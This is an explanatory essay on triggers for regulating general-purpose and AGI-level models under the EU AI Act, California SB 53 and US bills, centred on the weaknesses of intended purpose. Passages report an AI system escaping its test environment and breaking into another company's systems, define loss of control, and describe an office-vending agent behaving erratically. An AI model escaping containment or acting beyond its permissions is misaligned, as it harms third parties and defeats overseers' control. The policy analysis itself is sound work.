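# How a risk-based law can govern AGI: legal triggers other than intended purpose

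## Background: how a risk-based law decides what to regulate

A risk-based law imposes stricter duties the more risk the regulated thing poses. The best-known example for artificial intelligence (AI) is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide in its overview of the law, *AI Act*. California has since enacted a narrower law for the most capable models, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills of their own.

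The AI Act first sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the maker has in mind. That test works well enough for software that scores loan applications, but it gives no clear answer for a system that can do almost anything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, would be the extreme case. Lawmakers have therefore turned to other tests: whether a model is general-purpose, how much computing power was used to train it, how it performs on capability evaluations, and how large its developer is. Two of these tests can give opposite results for the same model.

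### Four levels of risk

*Article 3* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) summarizes the Act's approach as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." The Act aims to balance the reduction of risk against the benefits of AI and the cost of the rules, rather than to eliminate all risk or cut it until the costs become unbearable. By that standard, a law fails if it misses dangerous systems or burdens harmless ones.

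The highest of the European Commission's four risk levels covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council added it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026.

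High-risk systems come next. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Companies may sell them only after meeting requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares this level to the safety engineer's rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. If the best available measures still leave an unacceptable risk, nobody should deploy the system. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the duty of certain users to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights applies only from 2 December 2027.

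Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. Users must be told that a chatbot is a machine unless this is obvious, and whoever creates a deepfake must label it. Everything else counts as minimal risk and carries no duties under the Act. Teichmann places spam filters, video games and the vast majority of AI applications in this category.

These levels classify systems by their use. The law imposes no duties on a program that reads text to filter spam, but it treats one that reads text to reject applicants as high-risk, even if the two work in the same way. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, so during the negotiations the EU's lawmakers added separate rules for them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

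Ebers, whose research had the support of a technology trade association, considers this addition inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach, which in his view regulates the risks of applications, not the technology itself. But according to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. If that is right, some of the risk exists before anyone has chosen an application. The disagreement is about whether danger comes only from uses, or partly from what a model can do, whoever uses it. For weapons, the second view seems stronger, since no company would list weapon design among its product's uses.

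### Coverage, trigger and duty

Arguments about AI laws often confuse three questions: what the law covers, what triggers a duty, and what the duty requires. Coverage determines which things and people the law can apply to. A trigger is the legal test for whether a particular duty applies to a system, model or company. The EU AI Act covers CV-sorting software because it is an AI system on the EU market. The software's intended use in recruitment is the trigger, and the duty is to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act covers a spam filter for the same reason, but nothing about the filter triggers a duty.

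California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, separates the three more clearly. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Training such a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations makes it a "frontier model" and triggers a basic set of duties. Its developer must publish a short report when it releases the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer has additional, heavier duties. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments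 of the risks from using its models internally.

The same law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition describes the harm that the legislature wants to prevent, but the two thresholds determine whether a developer owes the duties, regardless of how dangerous its model is. The legislature concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

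The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, borrows much of California's wording, including the figure of 10^26 operations and most of the definition of catastrophic risk, but uses a different size test. A "large" developer is one that over three years had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A further category of "very large" developers would face assessment by a licensed outside body. Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), calls this a risk-based system with requirements that vary by developer size. The label "risk-based" therefore now covers laws that hardly consider use. Separating the trigger from the duty also makes it easier to see what an objection is about. A critic who finds outside assessment too burdensome objects to the duty, and changing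 the threshold would not answer that objection.

### Models, systems and companies

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product built around a model, including the interface, the instructions and any tools the model can use, such as a web browser. Article 3, in the European Commission's text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products.

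A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. One product can involve several companies. For example, a developer provides a model, a software firm builds a recruitment assistant on it and becomes the provider of that system, and an employer that buys and uses the assistant is its deployer.

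Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Californian figure of 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion operations. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but its abilities are harder to know in advance. EU lawmakers acknowledged in *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that the full range of a model's capabilities could become clearer after its release.

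### What AGI means, and why the definition is in dispute

The EU's AI Act does not include AGI among its 68 definitions, so the term is a description there rather than a legal category. It is also older than the current technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested the term in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Gubrud had already used it.

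Researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago, and notes that the same system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a model in 2023, people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it amounted to general intelligence.

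Comparison with humans does not settle what counts as AGI either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and because there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way of adding up the results. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and that each tends to reflect the strengths of the company's own product. It reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. She pointed to the coding ability of the company's model Claude, which she compared with that of Anthropic's top engineers.

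In a comment in *Nature*, four scholars at UC San Diego considered whether machines have attained human-like general intelligence. Johnson, introducing the comment for the University of California, writes that the future Alan Turing imagined in 1950 "is here". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus counter in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

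A legislature cannot wait for this dispute to end. A duty that began "when a system becomes AGI" would have no agreed starting date, and a company could pick whichever definition suited it. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, treats intelligence as a continuous quantity with many dimensions, which leaves no obvious place to draw a legal line. The practical approach is to name the harms and then look for a test that identifies the models likely to cause them.

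### The risks that lawmakers name

Nearly every text mentions misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act, describes the danger as significantly lower barriers for malicious actors, or a significant increase in the damage they can do. It applies this description to both hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

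The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California's law describes it more briefly as a model evading the control of its developer or user. In July 2026 this concern led to a House bill that would authorize the US government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

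Automated AI research is the use of AI to design and train further AI. The worry is that AI could advance too quickly for the people who are supposed to check it. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act mentions models "training other models" (European Commission), and two members of Congress have proposed that a federal testing centre track this ability. Representative Ro Khanna would go much further, with a planned bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

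Wide social harm is the loosest category. Recital 110 lists damage to democratic processes, disinformation, discrimination, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. From this group, the Code singles out harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and manipulation.

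California's definition requires deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident, so it excludes a slow erosion of trust in elections, which the EU's definition of "systemic risk" can include. This difference affects the choice of trigger, because a threshold that suits one kind of risk may miss another. A model's ability to help build a weapon depends mostly on its capabilities, but its ability to sway an electorate also depends on how many people use it.

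### Where AI stands in late 2026

Several of these risks have already materialized. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes an AI system that broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation in 2026 and, acting on its own, compromised another company's live systems. No federal agency knew about the episode in advance. Uuk reports a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, that incidents like the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. She appears to have been referring to the same episode.

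The largest AI laboratories increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and drive research, and their most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Axios reported in *AI+ Government* that Anthropic has warned that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

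The law is also in use. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents. Companies now need to know which rules apply to which model, and officials need to be able to check this.

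### Five test cases

Five situations put the competing triggers under strain. All of them are ordinary enough that a regulator could meet them.

- **Case A:** A company sells a general assistant under terms that exclude hiring, and an employer uses it to sort job applicants anyway.
- **Case B:** A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the small model nearly matches the large one.
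- **Case C:** A model gains much of its ability after training, when its developer gives it tools and lets it reason for longer before it answers.
- **Case D:** A developer uses a powerful model only inside its own company and does not release it.
- **Case E:** A developer publishes the weights of an open model, one that anybody can download, and another company modifies it.

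## Intended purpose as a trigger, and why general systems escape it

EU law used intended purpose to regulate ordinary products long before anyone applied it to AI. Under product safety law, the manufacturer names a product's purpose, and the safety requirements follow from it. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates this with geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer that sells the fabric for roads must meet one technical standard (EN 15382), and a manufacturer that sells it for dams must meet another (EN 13361). Whether a product is good enough also depends on its purpose. For example, a French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres too tall for the competitions its buyer had in mind.

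The AI Act inherited this approach. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) notes that the Commission adapted the draft's conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale, from EU product safety law. According to Boine and Rolnick, the drafters were thinking of statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. COMPAS worked from about half a dozen variables and did one job. Boine and Rolnick accept that intended purpose suits software of that kind.

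### How the test works in the AI Act

Article 3 of the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Officials determine that use from the provider's instructions, sales and promotional material and statements, and technical documentation. They therefore don't need to find out what anyone at the company privately had in mind, but the drawback is that they rely on documents the provider writes.

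The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might buy software to plan shifts and then use it to decide whom to dismiss. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of such misuse, but it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Under the text of the Act, a provider does not owe the high-risk duties merely because it can easily foresee employers sorting applicants with its chatbot.

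Article 6 decides which systems are high-risk, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, set out its two routes. The product route covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, such as a part of a medical device. The list route covers AI that the provider intends for a use in one of the eight areas of Annex III:

- biometrics
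- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex names particular uses. Boine and Rolnick tabulated the 2021 version of the list. In 18 of its 21 entries, an algorithm helps decide whether somebody gets a critical service or can exercise a right.

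A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk label. The final Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The provider makes this judgement itself, keeps a record of it and registers the system in a public database. The provider's own account therefore helps decide both whether a system enters the high-risk category and whether it can leave.

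For systems that remain in the category, intended purpose also determines how demanding the duties are. Under the 2021 draft, a provider did not have to test a system beyond what its purpose required. An error rate that is acceptable in a song-recognition app could be too high for a program that screens asylum claims.

Companies do not yet owe any of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for the list route from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and for the product route from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Recital 2, as reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market by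 the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels has only given itself more time. Because of the delay, nobody has yet enforced the high-risk rules, so the evidence on how well the trigger works comes from legal texts, drafting history and companies' preparations.

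### General systems in the drafts of the Act

*Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (Mahler, 2022) found that the Commission's 2021 proposal directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI, meaning AI that excels only within a given context. The proposal defined AI broadly enough that an AGI built with machine learning would probably have counted as an AI system, so the gap was more in the trigger than in the coverage. The AGI's provider would have owed no high-risk duties unless it intended the system for one of the uses in the proposal.

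Mahler did not think this needed fixing urgently. Mahler argued that regulating existing narrow AI should come first, because the more alarming scenarios, in which an AGI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, were highly uncertain. That priority is harder to defend now that general-purpose systems are the main products of the largest AI laboratories.

General systems were already known when the Commission published its proposal in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, one of the best language models of its day, ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick describe how the Council, which represents the member states, then changed its position. In November 2021 it proposed to declare that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would therefore have triggered no duties, and anyone who put it to a high-risk use would have become its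 provider. In May 2022 the Council instead proposed to place most of the high-risk requirements on the original providers. By November it had postponed the details to a later legal act. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council adopted that version. The EU eventually wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

Critics of intended purpose make four claims, which are not equally strong. Providers have to state a purpose before anyone can assess the risk. A general system has no bounded purpose to state. The provider can word the purpose to avoid the duties. And some risks people associate with AGI do not depend on any particular use.

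### Stating the purpose before assessing the risk

Many of the high-risk duties apply while a developer is still designing its system. The developer must reduce risks through the design itself and choose training data that represents the people customers will use the system on. Boine and Rolnick conclude that the rules "assume that the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". A geotextile manufacturer can adjust its fabric to the standard for dams, but the developer of a general system would need different data and methods for each possible use. There are too many uses to prepare for, and tailoring the system to each one would defeat the point of building a general system.

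One could reply that the purpose only has to be clear before deployment. A company that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for. It can test the tool on realistic job applications and retrain it if the results are poor. Much of the software industry already works this way. For example, a medical device can run on a general operating system, and the maker of the device is responsible for the device's safety.

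This reply works if the second company has the skills and information it needs. Boine and Rolnick doubt that it usually will, because many users of high-risk systems are schools, courts, emergency services and other local bodies. They would need the original training data to check whether it represents the local population, and most could not afford to retrain a model. The Digital Omnibus helps a little. When a new company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider must now hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. However, the European Parliament and Council kept an exception for an original provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An original provider can therefore avoid giving this help by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

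### Whether a general system has a purpose

Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, tests the idea of a bounded purpose on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with some autonomy. A provider could say that its agent is for "helping users", but that description is too broad to identify particular risks. A description precise enough to identify them would misrepresent a product that is valuable because it does whatever the user needs. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, likewise find general-purpose AI hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories because it has no specific purpose.

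Developers do not choose everything their systems can do. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who used a large language model to reproduce COMPAS's predictions of reoffending. Predicting reoffending was on the 2021 list of high-risk uses, and a general model could do it without being built for it.

The regulation of general tools such as cars and knives is a good argument for regulating general AI systems, but it does little to defend intended purpose as the trigger. A carmaker is responsible for the brakes even if the driver uses the car to commit a crime, and a knife manufacturer doesn't have to list everything its customers might cut. Under EU product safety law, a consumer product must be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Authorities can regulate these products because they can inspect the brakes or the handle and consider how people are likely to use them,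 without waiting for the manufacturer to declare a dangerous purpose.

Faroldi adds that the possible misuses of a coffee machine would fit on a short list, whereas a coding agent might do almost anything a computer can do, and can combine actions in ways its developer never anticipated. This is slightly overstated for deployed agents, which can act only through the tools and permissions they are given.

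A better objection is that Article 6 does not require a complete description of what a system is for. The test is only whether the provider intends one of the listed uses, which can be determined even for a general system. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a way to screen CVs, recruitment would be one of its intended purposes, however many others it had.

The difficult case is a provider that neither advertises a high-risk use nor forbids it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes lawyers who expect a dispute. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thinks providers could distinguish designing a system for a use from failing to prevent it. Regulators might answer that a provider whose usage policy includes a high-risk application has accepted it as a function of the system. They could also point to the Act's article on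 supervision, which mentions general-purpose systems that customers can use for at least one high-risk purpose.

A general system has many purposes, and the provider has considerable freedom to decide which of them count in law.

### Wording the purpose to avoid the duty

The Council's version of May 2022 would have made that freedom very easy to use. Providers of general systems would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements unless they had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would simply add the exclusion to their terms. The clause was later dropped, but providers still have an incentive to exclude high-risk uses. CEE Legal Matters reports that some have begun to forbid them in their licences, though it gives no figures to show how widespread the practice is.

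This happens in Case A, where an employer uses a general assistant for hiring in breach of the assistant's terms. The provider's documents name no use from Annex III, so the provider owes no high-risk duties. The employer has made the system high-risk by changing its purpose, so the Act treats the employer as the provider. The employer must now manage the risks and check the data, or face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

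A single employee might put a company in this position without management noticing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told the news service MLex, in an article that CEE Legal Matters republished, that the provisions could prove a "massive time bomb". In Case A, the trigger places responsibility on the employer, the party that knows least about the system. The company that built the assistant could test it properly but does not have to, and because its terms exclude hiring, it does not have to help the employer either.

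The intended-purpose test is defensible partly because a provider cannot erase a purpose with one clause. Article 3 also counts advertising, sales statements and technical documentation, so a company has a weak case if its terms ban use in recruitment but its brochures promote it. Exclusions can also lose a provider sales, because customers who want a hiring tool may choose a competitor that allows that use. Some exclusions are honest and useful, and a manufacturer that warns builders not to put its fabric in a dam is doing what product safety law is meant to encourage.

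These points limit the abuse, but they don't cover a provider that forbids customers from using its system for hiring, never advertises that use, and can see from its own records that customers do it every day. To cover that provider, the law would have to consider the uses a provider can foresee as well as those it declares.

The European Parliament and Council have already gone beyond intended purpose for one kind of harm. Their ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers the sale of a system whose design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company that sells an image generator can no longer protect itself by forbidding such images in its terms.

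Elsewhere, the same regulation relies partly on the provider's word when it redefines a safety component. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, and recital 7, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, leaves it to the provider to determine that function. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it. The legislators seem to have concluded that a declared purpose is convenient for sorting ordinary products but too easy to manipulate when the harm is serious.

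### Risks that do not depend on a particular use

Boine and Rolnick argue that an AI system can be dangerous even outside a high-stakes setting. Their clearest example is an open-source model whose purpose was to discover medicines. The data was neither biased nor faulty, but when researchers reversed the part of the model that steered it away from toxic substances, it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons.

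Somebody still had to misuse the model. Ebers, who wants the law to regulate applications rather than the technology, could say that the risk came from the new application and that the model alone harmed nobody. For weapons, this objection is fair. The example shows only that the dangerous use may be one the provider never intended, not that the model is dangerous regardless of use. Such a model still escapes the AI Act's trigger, because foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk.

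Loss of control is harder to describe as a use. In 2026, an AI system escaped from its testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's live systems. No customer had put it to a high-risk use, and any list of such uses would have missed it.

Even a clear and narrow purpose may reveal little about what an agent will do. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. The experiment shows an agent with a harmless, well-defined purpose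 behaving in ways that nobody could have predicted from that purpose, though the losses were trivial and so are no evidence of catastrophic risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's limits are clear when a company deploys it, an assumption that becomes fragile once systems can act and adapt by themselves. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) make a similar point about laws against misuse, which they welcome but consider insufficient while companies race toward AGI.

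### Faroldi's alternatives for AI agents

Faroldi takes the criticism furthest. He argues that product-style risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity somebody can estimate. Agents undermine the estimates as well as the purpose, because they change their surroundings as they work. Sending an email or starting a payment, for example, alters the situation in which the next harm might occur. He considers the problem conceptual, so better data and more careful testing would not solve it.

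Faroldi would still keep risk assessment for agents in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment or a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. He would measure the risk of the agent and its environment together. One measure is the expected gap in performance between an ideal agent and the actual one. Another is the sum of the agent's possible violations of set rules, such as a rule against deception, each weighted by its probability. To use either, evaluators must know the best course of action in advance or be able to estimate how often the agent will break the rules. Faroldi thinks this is possible for a bounded agent but not for a truly general one. If he is right, a regulator could still rely on intended purpose wherever a provider actually confines its agent to one job.

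Faroldi would model the regulation of general agents on how the law governs people. Criminal law applies to people without anyone first stating their intended purpose. Its prohibitions are addressed to them directly, and they are supposed to treat those prohibitions as reasons for acting. Faroldi wants developers to build agents that respond to legal norms in the same way. This is the weakest part of his case, because he says such agents would respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", and proper design is the unsolved problem. In the meantime, companies can be held accountable for their agents whether or not the agents understand the law.

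His most practical recommendation is that the AI Office commission an independent study of agents already on the market, to test whether providers can meaningfully carry out the Article 9 risk assessment for them, and where they cannot. The high-risk duties are postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, so the AI Office could commission the study before any provider has to comply.

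## Keeping purpose as the trigger: presumed uses, shared duties and rules for each sector

A legislature can answer some of these criticisms and still use purpose as its trigger. It can presume that a system sold for general use has high-risk purposes. It can pass duties along the supply chain to whichever company gives the system a high-risk purpose. Or it can write rules for hiring, lending and other uses without regulating the underlying models. The choice determines which company must do the testing and paperwork in Case A, where an employer sorts job applicants with a general assistant whose terms exclude hiring.

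### The Council's text of 2022

The Council of the European Union came close to such a presumption in its negotiating text of November 2022. Under a new Article 4b, certain requirements for high-risk systems would have applied to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, even if the provider intended none of those uses. The provider could avoid the requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses, in good faith, in its instructions or accompanying information.

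The Council left the practical details to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. The Commission would first have had to hold a consultation, assess the impact in detail, and consider what was technically feasible. According to the Council's covering note, the member states would "keep the final say".

Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that lawmakers should not leave such a central question to the EU's administration. Even people who wanted strict rules had some reason to agree, because a company could have known that the law covered its system without knowing what the law required. According to a later paper from the Council of the European Union, the Parliament proposed requirements for foundation models instead. The final Act has no Article 4b.

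### The Commission's draft guidelines of 2026

The presumption has since returned in a document with less legal force, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explains how to decide whether a system is high-risk under Article 6. Paragraph 12 covers general systems. Officials would look at the provider's contracts, terms of service, usage policy, instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If these present the system as suitable for almost any setting or task, without consistently restricting it or ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

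Providers could not always avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. The Commission would disregard an exclusion if the provider's examples or product positioning promoted the use anyway, and it expects any limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The many providers that advertise their products for human resources, recruitment or legal research may find this presumption hard to rebut.

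The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 July. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) still described it as a draft on 3 September, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expected the final version by the end of the year. The subtitle of an early comment, Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026), says the guidance "dropped consequential clarification on intended purpose". Smith seems to have used "dropped" to mean "released", not "deleted", because the post quotes paragraph 12 as the current text. DLA Piper quoted the same wording four weeks later.

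Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could reasonably argue to that court that Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and that a brochure that never mentions hiring does not specify it. The Commission notes in the draft that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet in paragraph 12 it uses foreseeability to help establish that purpose. The two can be reconciled if a use that the provider advertises in general terms and never excludes is not misuse, but it is uncertain whether the court would accept this.

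Dantas's *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* reports a broader objection from the large model providers, that the draft, read literally, would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk because customers can use such a model for any task. The Act's separate category for general-purpose models would then, they say, collapse. Dantas, who sits on the AI Act Advisory Forum for a Portuguese technology cooperative, replies that ability alone does not make a system high-risk under paragraph 12. The provider must also present the system as suitable for anything and fail to exclude the high-risk uses. Dantas adds that providers clearly can restrict their models, since they already train them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

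Dantas is right about the text, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. A request for a bomb recipe is recognizable whoever sends it. A recruiter's request to rank ten CVs looks much like a careers adviser's request to pick the clearest of ten sample CVs, so a filter strict enough to block one would often block the other. Paragraph 12 does not require such a filter. It requires consistent documents, so a provider could exclude hiring throughout its materials and stay outside the high-risk rules even if its customers used the system for hiring.

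A provider that excluded no uses might have to make one assistant meet the requirements for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and asylum decisions at the same time, although the test data needed and the errors that are acceptable differ for each use. Most providers would presumably exclude these uses from the standard product and sell a separate version to customers who want them. In the MLex article that CEE Legal Matters republished, Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing similarly said she could see a market emerging in which providers advertise both performance and the range of uses they allow.

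The same article raises a problem that the draft's general principles do not settle. Suppose OpenAI let a few valuable clients screen CVs with ChatGPT but forbade everyone else to do so. Either all of ChatGPT would become high-risk, or the clients' version would count as a separate system with its own purpose. The second reading seems more sensible, because otherwise the other customers would have duties for a use that their contracts forbid.

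### Passing duties along the supply chain

Article 25 of the Act deals with companies that take over or change a system after someone else has put it on the market. The European Commission lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can acquire a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
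- It changes the purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer can change an assistant's purpose without any engineering, by giving it job applications to assess. The employer should then answer for that use, just as a builder who puts the fabric sold for roads into a dam should answer for the dam.

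However, the new provider needs information that only the original provider has. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to share it, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, customers of a general assistant would rarely benefit from the duty to help. If the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, it owes them no help. If it excludes nothing, its system is high-risk from the start, so a customer that uses it for hiring has not made it high-risk and does not become a new provider. The duty would matter mainly for systems with a limited stated purpose. For example, a customer might screen CVs with a tool sold for summarizing reports, whose provider said nothing about recruitment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify how the two provisions fit together.

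Dividing responsibility also becomes harder when customers change the technology itself. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI supply chain with American product liability law. Under that law, a component supplier is liable for an injury only if the component is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. This rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. A brake pad is still a brake pad after a mechanic fits it to a car, but fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, changes the component. A court would have to reconstruct who changed what and how each change contributed to the harm, which would make cases longer and more expensive.

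This difficulty arises in Case E, where another company modifies an open model, but mostly not in Case A, because the employer uses the assistant without modifying it.

### Regulating uses and leaving models alone

Wang and colleagues, from Stanford, UCLA, Brown University and Microsoft Research, also make the fullest case for directing the law at applications. They begin with older, task-specific systems, such as those that score loan applicants or screen tenants. These systems differ technically, but they all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. A regulator can write one set of rules for them because the rules serve the same aim in each case.

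A general-purpose model has no comparable shared function. The concern is unsuitable material when it writes children's stories, invented facts and leaked client information when it drafts legal documents, and security flaws when it writes software. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each use risky. It can rely only on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it, which are easy to measure but are a poor guide to most harms. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

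They argue that testing has the same problem. Evaluators can check a loan-scoring system against known outcomes, using the kind of data it will receive, and another team can repeat the check. A general model has no single task to check it against, and its behaviour depends on how a customer prompts it, fine-tunes it and fits it into an organization. For example, a hiring tool might discriminate at one company because managers follow its rankings blindly, and do little harm at another where managers ignore the rankings, a difference that testing the model alone would not reveal.

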